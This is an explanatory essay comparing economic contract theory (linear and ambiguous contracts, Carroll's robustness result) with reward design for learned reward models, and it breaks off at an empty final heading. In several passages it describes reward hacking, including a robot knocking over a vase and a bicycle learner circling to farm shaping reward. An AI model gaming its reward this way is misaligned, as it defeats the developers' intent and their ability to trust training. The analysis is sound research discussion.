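# Linear rewards under specification uncertainty: what contract theory proves and whether it holds for learned reward models

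## Contracts, reward functions and three meanings of "linear"

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can use payments to steer another party, the agent, whose interests differ. One of the simplest arrangements is the linear contract, under which the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value, as with a sales commission. In theory, a principal can usually do better with a more complicated contract, so economists have long wondered why real contracts are so simple. Part of the answer appears to be that linear contracts are robust, meaning that they keep some useful property when one of the parties is unsure about something.

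*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a principal can gain by leaving a cautious agent unsure which of several payment rules will apply, and that the gain disappears when every rule must be linear.

Developers of AI systems seem to face a related problem. They train a system by scoring its behaviour, but they cannot say exactly what the right scores would be, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour nobody meant to reward. Whether the economists' result implies that a linear reward would be safer depends a good deal on the meaning of "linear", and also of "shaping" and "robust", since people use all three words in more than one way.

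### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

The basic model is the hidden-action model. An agent picks one of several actions. Each action has a cost, which the agent bears, and leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. The principal sees the outcome but not the action (a shop owner sees the day's takings, not how hard the assistant tried), and so can only attach payments to outcomes. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Call its three actions idling, ordinary work and hard work:

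| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of outcome worth 0 | Chance of outcome worth 1 | Chance of outcome worth 7 | Average worth to principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Hard work | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

Suppose the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. Ordinary work then earns the agent 2 on average and costs 1, leaving 1. Hard work earns 8/3 on average and costs 2, leaving 2/3. The agent therefore chooses ordinary work, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2 on average. The principal's best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise, which makes the agent indifferent between ordinary and hard work. By the usual convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the agent works hard and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 on average.

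A linear contract sets the payment for each outcome to t = αr, where r is what the outcome is worth to the principal and α is a share between 0 and 1. At α = 1/4 the agent is just willing to do ordinary work, and the principal keeps three quarters of 4, which is 3. At α = 1/2 the agent is just willing to switch to hard work, and the principal keeps half of 6, which is also 3. No other share does better, so the principal gets half a unit less than the 3.5 from the optimal contract, even in a toy case where everything is known. The argument for accepting that loss is that the optimal contract relies on exact probabilities and costs, and Dütting and colleagues point out that optimal contracts are sensitive to small changes in them.

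Two background assumptions have no clear counterpart in AI training. The first is that payments cannot be negative, which economists call limited liability. The second is that one action costs the agent nothing, which represents the agent's freedom to reject the contract.

### How a reward trains a learner

The reward function in reinforcement learning corresponds to the payment rule in the hidden-action model. It assigns a number to each action in each situation. The developer trains a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

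Programmers can write a reward by hand for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for a good answer, so developers fit one to human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a collection called PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The human rater preferred the second answer. A developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y).

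The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same prompt,

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores one point higher is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The developer looks for the network parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The size of a difference is informative only because the formula assumes noisy choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons of exactly this form reveal how much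 better one option is, while perfectly consistent ones would reveal only the order. This result requires unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the formula exactly, which real raters' errors presumably don't.

The developer then trains the language model on the learned score, normally with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage. With the penalty, the objective is the expected score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' response probabilities differ. The penalty is used because the learned score, or proxy reward, only stands in for the true reward, the function that would score behaviour as the developer really wants. Usually nobody can observe the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

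### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explicitly compares reward functions to contracts. It starts from the commonplace in law and economics that nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday makes no provision for a hurricane that wipes out the crop.

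They argue that designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons. Designers fail to think of everything, or they stop because more engineering is expensive. They also have to leave out terms that no known technique can learn, just as a contract cannot usefully include terms that a court cannot verify. Some gaps are deliberate, because people expect to renegotiate the contract or revise the reward once they know more. They call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

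Their most useful example comes from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room, and a vase is in its way. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same written terms would walk around it, because the law, the risk of being fired and ordinary shame also constrain the worker, while the robot has only its reward function.

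The comparison is imperfect in several ways, one of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise themselves. A human agent has their own preferences and needs a reason to put them aside, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle there is no conflict for a contract to settle. They reply that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from the true one.

That reply seems right, but other differences remain. In the hidden-action model, the principal wants to pay less because every unit the agent receives is a unit the principal loses. A learner's reward is a number in a computer, and the developer loses nothing by doubling it. A learner also has no outside option. The penalty for leaving the reference policy does look a little like a cost of effort, with the reference policy as the free action. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) sets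 out a principal-agent model in which the language model is the agent and a related entropy term enters its best response. But in training, the developer chooses how large the penalty is.

It isn't clear that a learner seeks reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that under common training methods, reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and that a trained system need not value the reward itself. A system rewarded for putting away trash may just learn to put away trash. If so, "an agent that maximises its expected payment" describes the training pressure better than it describes the trained system's motives.

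Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who consulted contract theorists about what their models imply for AI risk, warn more generally in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that changing a model's assumptions can overturn its results. The vast majority of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and most assume that someone can enforce the contract. A commenter on their post replied that the "contract" with an AI is a metaphor for directly setting what the system is motivated to do, so no court has to enforce it. That reply works only if training instils the motive that the reward describes, which Turner doubts.

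### Three meanings of "linear"

In contract theory, "linear" means proportional to the principal's own outcome, t = αr, where r is what the principal actually cares about, measured without error. The closest AI equivalent would be a proxy reward equal to α times the true reward, so the same policies would be best under both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make nearly this point about the extreme case, in which the agent pays a lump sum and then collects all the returns. Economists call this "selling the firm to the agent", and the AI counterpart is a robot endowed with the true human utility function. The developer's difficulty is that nobody can write that function down.

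In machine learning, a linear reward more often means a weighted sum of features, θ·φ. Someone picks measurable features φ of the behaviour, such as a car's speed and how often it brakes hard, and only the weights θ remain to be set. "Feature-linear" is a clearer name for this. A feature-linear reward matches a linear contract only if the true reward is the same weighted sum, up to scale. If the features leave out something people care about, such as courtesy to other drivers, the reward is wrong even though it is still linear.

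Being a weighted sum is also less distinctive than it sounds, because most neural reward models end in a linear layer. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers φ(x, y), 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the score is a weighted sum of those. If φ stays fixed, fitting the weights under the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and train the whole network. The features then move along with the weights, towards whatever predicted the raters' choices. So the contrast that matters is between features fixed in advance and features learned. (Freezing a pretrained network and fitting only the last layer falls somewhere in between: the features stay put,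 but nobody picked them for their meaning.)

"Linear" can also describe what a developer does to a score after computing it. Rescaling a score r to c·r + d, with c positive, is linear, but clipping it or passing it through an S-shaped curve is not. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several adjustments of both kinds. Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation is, at any one moment, a linear rescaling. Clipping scores at one standard deviation either side of the mean is nonlinear, as is the paper's own proposal, σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response.

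Bending the score never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it can change which policy training prefers, because training maximises the average score. If one policy always scores 2 and another scores 0 or 5 with equal chance, the second has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. Capping scores at 3 lowers its average to 1.5, so the first policy is preferred. The S-shaped σ also reverses the order, giving the second policy an average of roughly 0.75 against 0.88 for the first. This reversal is a defect if one trusts the score of 5, and the purpose of bending if one doesn't. Rescaling the score without bending it also has an effect when there is a penalty for drift, since doubling the score does the same as halving τ.

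### Two meanings of "shaping"

Fu and colleagues call all of these adjustments reward shaping, and plenty of researchers use the term for any change to a training reward. It has an older and much stricter use. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a developer can add, usually to speed up learning, without changing which policy is best. Their answer is potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a the term

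F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the step into a state adds its discounted potential and the step out subtracts it, so these additions cancel and leave only the negative of the starting state's potential (provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends). Actions can't affect this remaining term, so every policy's total from a given start shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

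Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show what happens otherwise. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. The developer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the added reward instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 from one position to the next, moving back also loses the 3 points gained by moving forward. Each lap then loses 2 points, as it did before the change. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered this problem in practice when they rewarded a learner for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

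Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result about which changes preserve a reward's meaning. A change that preserves every preference between gambles over whole courses of behaviour can only multiply the reward by a positive constant, add a potential-based term with the same potential at every starting state, or alter the reward for moves that can never occur. Clipping the reward or passing it through an S-shaped curve can therefore change some of these preferences.

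The guarantee concerns which policies are better, not how quickly a learner finds them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the learner's initial value estimates. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms that lack the guarantee. A finding that reward shaping helped therefore does not establish that the best policy stayed the same.

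### Whose uncertainty?

"Robust" also has more than one meaning. One concerns whether the principal can exploit the agent's uncertainty, and *Ambiguous Contracts* studies this question. The principal offers a set of payment functions, as when a contract requires "due diligence" without defining it. The agent is max-min, meaning that it judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Dütting and colleagues accept that vagueness often reflects the impossibility of being precise, but they study deliberate vagueness. They call a class of contracts ambiguity-proof if the principal gains nothing from such vagueness, and this property protects the agent.

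Economists also study whether a contract protects the principal from the principal's own ignorance. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when a principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee. In *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) call their work fundamentally different from this kind of research, because in their model the principal introduces ambiguity deliberately and the agent is averse to it.

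A developer who does not know which reward is right has more in common with Carroll's principal, because it would make no sense to keep a language model guessing in order to pay it less. The match is still loose, since Carroll's principal knows exactly what each outcome is worth and is unsure what the agent can do, whereas the developer is unsure what the outcomes are worth.

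## What the theorem on ambiguous contracts proves

The short proofs in *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting et al., *Econometrica*, 2024) show that the result about linear contracts depends less on linearity than its statement suggests.

Formally, an ambiguous contract is a set of payment functions, τ = {t¹, …, tᵏ}, plus an action that the principal recommends. Vague wording can create such a set, as can missing terms or fine print that nobody can get through, and the principal, a court or chance may eventually settle which function applies. The max-min agent gives each action i the value

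V(i) = (lowest average payment for i under any t in τ) − (cost of i)

and takes the action with the highest value.

The model also requires the set to be consistent, meaning that every payment function in it must cost the principal the same on average if the agent takes the recommended action. Otherwise the agent could reasonably doubt that the principal would ever use the expensive ones. The principal loses nothing by meeting this requirement. If one function costs more than the cheapest, the principal can shrink all its payments in proportion until the average costs match. This leaves the worst case for the recommended action unchanged and makes no other action more attractive.

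### A pair of contracts that beats any single one

One of the paper's examples has four outcomes, worth 0, 32, 33 and 34 to the principal. Call its four actions idling, light work, steady work and hard work:

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 32 | Chance of 33 | Chance of 34 | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light work | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |
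| Steady work | 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| Hard work | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33.4 |

A single contract can easily obtain hard work. The principal pays 30 for the outcome worth 34 and nothing for the others. Only hard work can produce that outcome. An agent who works hard earns 12 on average, which just covers the cost, and the principal keeps 21.4.

Steady work would leave the principal 21.5 if the agent did it for an average payment of 11, but no single contract achieves this. The payments for 32 and 33 would have to add up to 22. The payment for 32 can't exceed 5/3, or the agent would prefer light work, and the payment for 33 can't exceed 20, or the agent would prefer hard work. Those limits add up to less than 22. The cheapest single contract for steady work costs 11.25 and pays nothing for the best outcome. If better outcomes must pay at least as much as worse ones, the cost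 rises to 23.5. (The paper lists a payment of 25 for this case, but payments of 0, 22.5, 24.5 and 24.5 also make steady work the agent's best choice.) The most the principal can keep with a single contract is therefore 21.4.

Now suppose the principal offers two contracts without saying which applies. The low-threshold contract pays 11 for any outcome worth at least 32, or (0, 11, 11, 11). The high-threshold contract pays 22 for any outcome worth at least 33, or (0, 0, 22, 22). After subtracting costs, the agent can expect:

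| Action | Under the low threshold | Under the high threshold | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light work | 5.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Steady work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard work | −1 | 10 | −1 |

The agent judges each action by whichever contract would pay less for that action. Light work looks bad because the threshold might be high, and hard work looks bad because the bonus might be only 11. Steady work breaks even under both contracts, so it ties with idling. The agent then follows the recommendation to do steady work, and the principal keeps 32.5 − 11 = 21.5. Either contract alone would leave the principal with less. The agent would choose light work under the low threshold, leaving 12.6, and hard work under the high threshold, leaving 11.4.

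The same logic gives the general form of the best ambiguous contract. For each rival action, the set must include a payment function under which that action does no better than the recommended one. So with n actions, n − 1 functions are enough, and each can pay for just one outcome. If payments must not fall as outcomes improve, each function can be a single bonus paid for any outcome at or above a threshold. If costlier actions also make better outcomes relatively more likely, as in this example, two functions are enough, one to rule out cheaper actions and one to rule out costlier ones. Dütting and colleagues see a similar arrangement in university promotions, where an assistant professor knows roughly that good research earns promotion and outstanding research earns more, but not where the thresholds lie or how large the raises are.

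The idea of ambiguous contracts comes from work on selling. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017) found that a seller facing a cautious buyer can gain by offering a set of simple selling mechanisms and leaving the buyer unsure which one applies. With N types of buyer, N − 1 mechanisms are enough, and as N grows the seller comes arbitrarily close to taking the whole surplus. In their setting, though, the consistency requirement does limit the seller.

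### Why a class must be ordered

A class of payment functions is ordered if, for any two functions t and t′ in it, either t(x) ≥ t′(x) for every outcome value x or t(x) ≤ t′(x) for every x. Their graphs may touch but never cross. The theorem is that a class is ambiguity-proof if and only if it is ordered. (It assumes that payments depend only on what an outcome is worth.)

Suppose first that the principal offers a consistent set from an ordered class. One function in the set pays no more than any of the others for every outcome, so its average payment is the lowest for every action, whatever the probabilities. The agent therefore judges every action by this function and behaves as it would if the principal had offered that function alone. By consistency, the principal also pays the same in both cases, so it gains nothing from the rest of the set.

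For the converse, suppose the class contains two functions that cross, with t paying more than t′ for outcome x₁ and less for outcome x₂. Dütting and colleagues construct a situation in which the pair achieves something that no single contract can:

1. Let d₁ and d₂ be the sizes of the gaps between the two payments at x₁ and x₂. Set q₁ = d₂/(d₁ + d₂) and q₂ = d₁/(d₁ + d₂). If x₁ occurs with probability q₁ and x₂ with probability q₂, both functions pay the same on average.
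2. Let action 1 always produce x₁, let action 2 always produce x₂, and let action 3 produce each of them with probabilities q₁ and q₂.
3. Set the cost of action 1 to the smaller of the two payments for x₁, the cost of action 2 to the smaller of the two payments for x₂, and the cost of action 3 to the common average payment. Then subtract the same constant from all three costs so that the cheapest action is free.

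Under the pair of contracts, all three actions have the same worst case for the agent, so it follows a recommendation to take action 3. No single contract can get the agent to take action 3. Choosing action 1 with probability q₁ and action 2 with probability q₂ would produce each outcome as often as action 3 does, so the agent would earn the same average payment at a lower cost. At least one of those two actions must therefore leave the agent better off than action 3.

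For example, the two threshold contracts pay 11 and 0 for the outcome worth 32, and 11 and 22 for the outcome worth 33. Their payments differ by 11 for each outcome, so q₁ and q₂ are both 1/2, and the three actions cost the agent 0, 11 and 11. Action 3 is the steady work of the earlier example. A single contract that pays a for 32 and b for 33 leaves the agent a from action 1, b − 11 from action 2 and (a + b)/2 − 11 from action 3. The first two average (a + b)/2 − 5.5, so at least one of them beats action 3.

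In this illustration the principal would not want action 3, since action 1 delivers 32 for free. But ambiguity-proofness is defined action by action, so a class fails if ambiguity makes any action cheaper or newly attainable, even one that a sensible principal would pass over. The converse therefore gives less reason to worry about crossing contracts than it first appears to. The other half of the proof, which the result for linear contracts relies on, does not have this weakness.

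### Where linear contracts pass and similar ones fail

If α is at least as large as β, the linear contract αr pays at least as much as βr whenever r is zero or more. So if no outcome has negative value, the class of linear contracts is ordered and hence ambiguity-proof.

For example, if a firm tells a cautious salesperson that the commission will be either 10% or 30%, the salesperson will act as if it were 10%. The firm could have got the same effort by promising 10%. The theorem only shows that the firm can't profit from the vagueness. The vagueness could still do harm, since a firm promising 30% might have got more work.

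Linear contracts αr are ordered, meaning that a larger share always pays at least as much, only if r is never negative. If an outcome is worth −10, a half share pays −5 and a tenth share pays −1, so the larger share pays less and the two payment lines cross at r = 0. Limited liability would also rule out αr here because it forbids negative payments. One fix is to pay α(r − b), where b is a fixed floor no higher than the value of the worst outcome. These contracts are ordered, but if b is −200 and α is 10%, the agent receives 20 for an outcome worth nothing.

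Several classes that look just as simple are not ordered:

| Class (outcomes worth 0 or more) | Ordered? | Two members that cross |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, αr | Yes | None |
| Fixed power, αr^d with the same d throughout | Yes | None |
| Affine, a base payment plus a share | No | 10 + 0.1r and 0.5r, at r = 25 |
| Polynomial | No | r and r², at r = 1 |
| Monotone, never falling as r rises | No | The two threshold contracts |

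A class of contracts is ambiguity-proof if the principal can vary only one thing and moving it in one direction never lowers any payment. The contracts αr² meet this condition even though they are curved. Affine contracts are straight lines, but they are not ambiguity-proof as a class because a higher base payment can go with a lower share. Any fixed, non-negative payment schedule multiplied by an uncertain scale is ambiguity-proof. So is a bonus of known size with an uncertain threshold, because a lower threshold never pays less. The pair in the four-outcome example worked only because the threshold and the bonus were uncertain together, with the larger bonus attached to the higher threshold.

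### What linearity costs, and whom it protects

In the four-outcome example, linear contracts are expensive for the principal. A share of about 5.2% (1/19.2) is just enough to get the agent to do light work, and it leaves the principal 18.2. Steady work requires a share of about 75%, which leaves only 8.1, and hard work would require more than 100%. The best linear contract therefore earns the principal 18.2, which is 3.2 less than the best single contract earns (21.4), while the manoeuvre it rules out is worth 0.1.

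The agent does not benefit either, because its average gain after costs is zero under the linear contract, the best single contract and the ambiguous pair. Other examples in the paper come out differently. In one, the agent can try project A, project B or both. Trying one project costs 1/4 and succeeds half the time. Trying both costs 3/4 and always brings exactly one success, equally likely to be A or B. A success is worth 2. The best single contract pays 1 for either success, which is also a linear contract with a half share. The agent tries both and gains 1/4, and the principal keeps 1. The ambiguous pair consists of one contract that pays 3/2 only for a success at A and another that pays 3/2 only for a success at B. An agent that tries a single project may then face the contract that pays nothing for it. Trying both pays 3/4 on average under either contract, so the principal keeps 5/4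 and the agent gains nothing.

In a third example ambiguity helps both parties, because it persuades the agent to take a costlier and much more productive action. The best linear contract can be worked out for each example:

| Example | Best linear contract | Best single contract | Best ambiguous contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | Principal 18.2, agent 0 | Principal 21.4, agent 0 | Principal 21.5, agent 0 |
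| Two projects | Principal 1, agent 0.25 | Principal 1, agent 0.25 | Principal 1.25, agent 0 |
| Costlier action | Principal 3, agent 0 | Principal 3, agent 0 | Principal 4, agent 0.2 |

Insisting on a linear contract protects the agent only in the two-project example. Dütting and colleagues suggest that parties may restrict themselves to ambiguity-proof contracts because ambiguity can burden agents, and they offer this as one possible reason among several for the popularity of commissions. That modest claim seems right. Another explanation, based on the principal's ignorance of what the agent can do, doesn't require the agent to be cautious.

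### How large the gain from ambiguity can be

The paper measures the possible gain by the ambiguity gap, the largest ratio of what the principal keeps with the best ambiguous contract to what the principal keeps with the best single one. When no outcome has negative value, the gap is exactly n − 1 for n actions. The proof that it is no larger uses linear contracts. The principal can never keep more than the whole surplus from the best action, and some contract that pays a fixed share (measured from the worst outcome) secures at least 1/(n − 1) of that surplus. Ambiguity therefore adds nothing when there are two actions. With four actions, it can at most triple what the principal keeps, though it adds less than half a percent in the four-outcome example.

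If outcomes can have negative value, there is no limit to how much more the principal can earn with an ambiguous contract than with a single one. The paper's example has a gain worth 200 and two kinds of loss, each worth −200, though the paper lets the 200 vary. One action costs 20 and brings the gain 60% of the time and each loss 20% of the time, so it is worth 40 on average. Two other actions cost 10 each, and each brings the gain half the time and one particular loss the other half. With a single contract, the principal would have to pay 60 on average for the 20-cost action, so it does better to offer nothing and earns nothing. With an ambiguous pair of contracts, the principal pays 20 on average for that action and keeps 20.

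One contract in that pair pays 100 for the first kind of loss, and the other pays 100 for the second. The agent earns money only when things go badly, which no employer would agree to. The examples that attain the n − 1 bound are also odd, since one of their contracts pays an enormous sum for an outcome worth nothing. The bounds hold mathematically, but they are probably a poor guide to what a real principal could gain.

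Real contracts are also unlikely to leave open as many as n − 1 payment rules. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting et al., 2025) limits the set to k contracts and shows that the best such set comes from dividing the rival actions into k groups. For each group, the principal finds the cheapest contract that makes the recommended action at least as good for the agent as everything in the group, then adds a flat amount to the cheaper contracts so that all k cost the same. In one example with three rival actions, a contract costing 8/9 on average covers two of the rivals and a contract costing 6/9 covers the third, so the principal adds 2/9 to every payment in the cheaper contract. The principal keeps 10/9 with this pair, compared with 4/3 with three contracts and 1 with one.

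With k contracts, the principal can always keep at least 1/(n − k) of what an unlimited set would bring. In the worst cases it keeps no more than 1/(⌊(n − 2)/k⌋ + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. Having n − 2 contracts instead of n − 1 can therefore halve what the principal keeps. Finding the best division into groups is NP-hard for most values of k, meaning that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, although it is easy when k is 1 or close to n − 1. Both findings make deliberate ambiguity less of a threat where a contract has only a few plausible readings. They are less reassuring where costlier actions reliably make better outcomes more likely, because the principal then needs only two contracts.

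### An agent that tosses a coin

All of this assumes that the agent picks one action rather than randomizing. In the two-project example, suppose it tosses a coin and tries A on heads and B on tails. Under the contract that pays 3/2 for a success at A, it has a one in four chance of being paid, so it earns 3/8 on average, or 1/8 after the cost of 1/4. The contract that pays for B also leaves 1/8, so the worst case is 1/8, compared with −1/4 for trying A alone or B alone. Tossing the coin also beats trying both projects, which leaves 0, so the ambiguous pair of contracts no longer gets the agent to try both. To do that, the principal has to pay 1 on average, the same as with a single contract.

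The four-outcome example fails in the same way. An agent that chooses light work with probability 5/8 and hard work with probability 3/8 gains 3.125 on average under either threshold contract. The principal then gets about 16.3, less than the 21.4 it could get from a single contract.

Dütting and colleagues prove that if an ambiguous contract succeeds with an agent that can randomise, as trained policies generally do, then some single contract gives both parties the same payoffs. The proof uses a game in which the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and an opponent chooses the payment function that is worst for the agent, among those that cost the principal the same if the agent follows the recommendation. By the min-max theorem of game theory, neither side gains from moving second. The opponent therefore has one payment function under which the agent can't do better than by following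 the recommendation, and the principal can offer that function on its own.

Researchers have long disputed whether a coin toss removes ambiguity. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people don't choose as if they attached probabilities to events. Typically, they prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that they could create known odds themselves by tossing a coin. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, illustrate his argument with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on white wins 49% of the time. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the second urn contains.

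Critics reply that the order of events matters. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, points out that once the coin has landed, the person holds an ordinary bet on green or on yellow, with odds as unknown as before. Similarly, with the two projects, if the coin comes up heads, the agent may look again at trying A, see a worst case of −1/4, and prefer to do nothing. The hedge works only if the agent sticks to the toss or judges the plan as a whole. Saito's model gives one weight to the agent's view before the toss and another to the view after it. Raiffa's position and the view that the coin is useless are both special cases.

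Later theories also disagree on this. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), the coin may remove part of the ambiguity, because the person believes that nature has settled some of what is unknown before the choice and will settle the rest afterwards. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) models someone who dislikes tossing the coin first. Someone who tosses a coin between a bet on the temperature in Athens and one on the temperature in Beijing has to think about two unfamiliar climates and still ends up with an ambiguous bet.

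Experiments suggest that people seldom make Raiffa's hedge on their own but often accept it when someone else provides it. When Kuzmics and colleagues offered only the three colours, 45% of subjects bet on white. That share was 27% among subjects who watched a video explaining Raiffa's argument with an imaginary coin. It was 58% among those who also watched a video with essentially the critics' argument, that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. Each group had only 44 to 60 people. Other subjects had the additional option of letting a real coin decide between green and yellow, tossed by a third party after the balls were drawn. Among these subjects, 23% of those who had watched both videos bet on white, and 55% took the coin.

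*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with more than 400 subjects, who could win €10 on a bag of known contents or €10.20 on a bag of unknown contents. About half chose the known bag when they made a single choice. When subjects made several choices and a die decided which one counted, only 25% to 29% consistently chose this way, apparently because many treated the die as a hedge. Rolling the die before or after the draws from the bags made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with theories that depend on timing. In a follow-up, the unknown bag was filled only after subjects had chosen, which in theory makes a mental coin toss useless. Behaviour did not change, so subjects probably hadn't been tossing mental coins.

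These experiments used small bets on balls and chips, and employment contracts may well be different. Still, the results suggest that the version of the theorem without randomisation describes an unaided person who is cautious about unknown odds fairly well. About half the subjects in the single-choice experiment showed no such caution.

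## Why linear contracts protect a principal who knows little

The theorem on ambiguous contracts assumes a cautious agent. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) instead assumes a cautious principal and an agent that maximises its expected payment minus cost. The principal can't assign probabilities to the actions it doesn't know about, so it judges each contract by the lowest expected payoff it could receive under that contract. No contract does better on this test than the best linear one.

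### How a share becomes a guarantee

Suppose the principal knows one way to do a job, which produces 10 and costs the agent 2, and offers the agent 40% of the output. Working the known way leaves the agent 4 − 2 = 2. The agent may have options the principal doesn't know about, but it will choose one only if its average payment minus its cost is at least 2. Costs can't be negative, so the average payment must also be at least 2. The principal keeps the other 60% of the output, which is 1.5 times the agent's payment, so it gets at least 3 on average, whatever else the agent can do.

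In general, if the agent keeps a share α and can secure a gain of V from the known actions,

principal's average payoff ≥ ((1 − α)/α) · V.

This bound is exact because the agent might have a free action that produces 5 on average, or very slightly more to break the tie. The agent would choose that action, and the principal would get 3.

The agent's gain from the known action is V = 10α − 2, so the principal is guaranteed (1 − α)(10 − 2/α). This guarantee is zero at a 20% share, because the agent gains nothing from the known action, and at a 100% share, because the principal keeps nothing. The best share is √(2/10), or about 45%, which guarantees (√10 − √2)², or about 3.06. If the principal knows several actions, it bases the share on the one where the square root of average output exceeds the square root of cost by the most.

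This caution is expensive, because a principal who was sure that the agent had no other options could pay a 20% share and keep 8. It also changes which share is best. In the earlier example of idling, ordinary work and hard work, shares of 25% and 50% each left the principal 3 when it knew all the agent's possible actions. If the agent may have other actions, the 50% share guarantees only 1 and the 25% share guarantees nothing. The best guarantee is about 1.07, from a share of about 58%. Carroll therefore warns economists not to cite the theorem to justify using linear contracts for convenience in models that assume full knowledge.

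### What an unknown action can do to a bonus

Output can be anything from 0 to 20. Each contract below pays the agent 4 for an output of 10, so the principal keeps 6 if the agent works in the way the principal knows about.

| Contract | Worst free action for the principal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of output | Produces 5 on average | 3 |
| Bonus of 4 for output of at least 5 | Produces 5 half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.5 |
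| 4% of output squared | Produces 20 one time in eight, otherwise nothing | 0.5 |
| Bonus of 4 for output of at least 10 | Produces 10 half the time, otherwise nothing | 3 |

Each free action earns the agent 2 on average, as much as the known one. With the lower bonus threshold, the agent can earn that by just reaching 5 half the time, much as sales staff can game a quota. Under the squared contract, the agent can earn it by gambling on a rare large success.

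The bonus for reaching 10 matches the 40% share only because the known action always produces exactly 10. If it produced 5 or 15 with equal chance, the 40% share would still guarantee the principal 3, but the best single-threshold bonus, about 7.75 for reaching 15, would guarantee only about 1.75. Carroll proves that if every known action other than doing nothing can produce every output, only linear contracts are optimal.

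This theorem differs from the one about ambiguity because protecting the principal and being ambiguity-proof are separate properties. The squared contract gives the principal very little protection, even though contracts that pay a share of output squared are ambiguity-proof as a class. Contracts with a base payment plus a share are not ambiguity-proof as a class, but each still guarantees the principal what its share alone would, minus the base payment.

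### Why no other contract guarantees more

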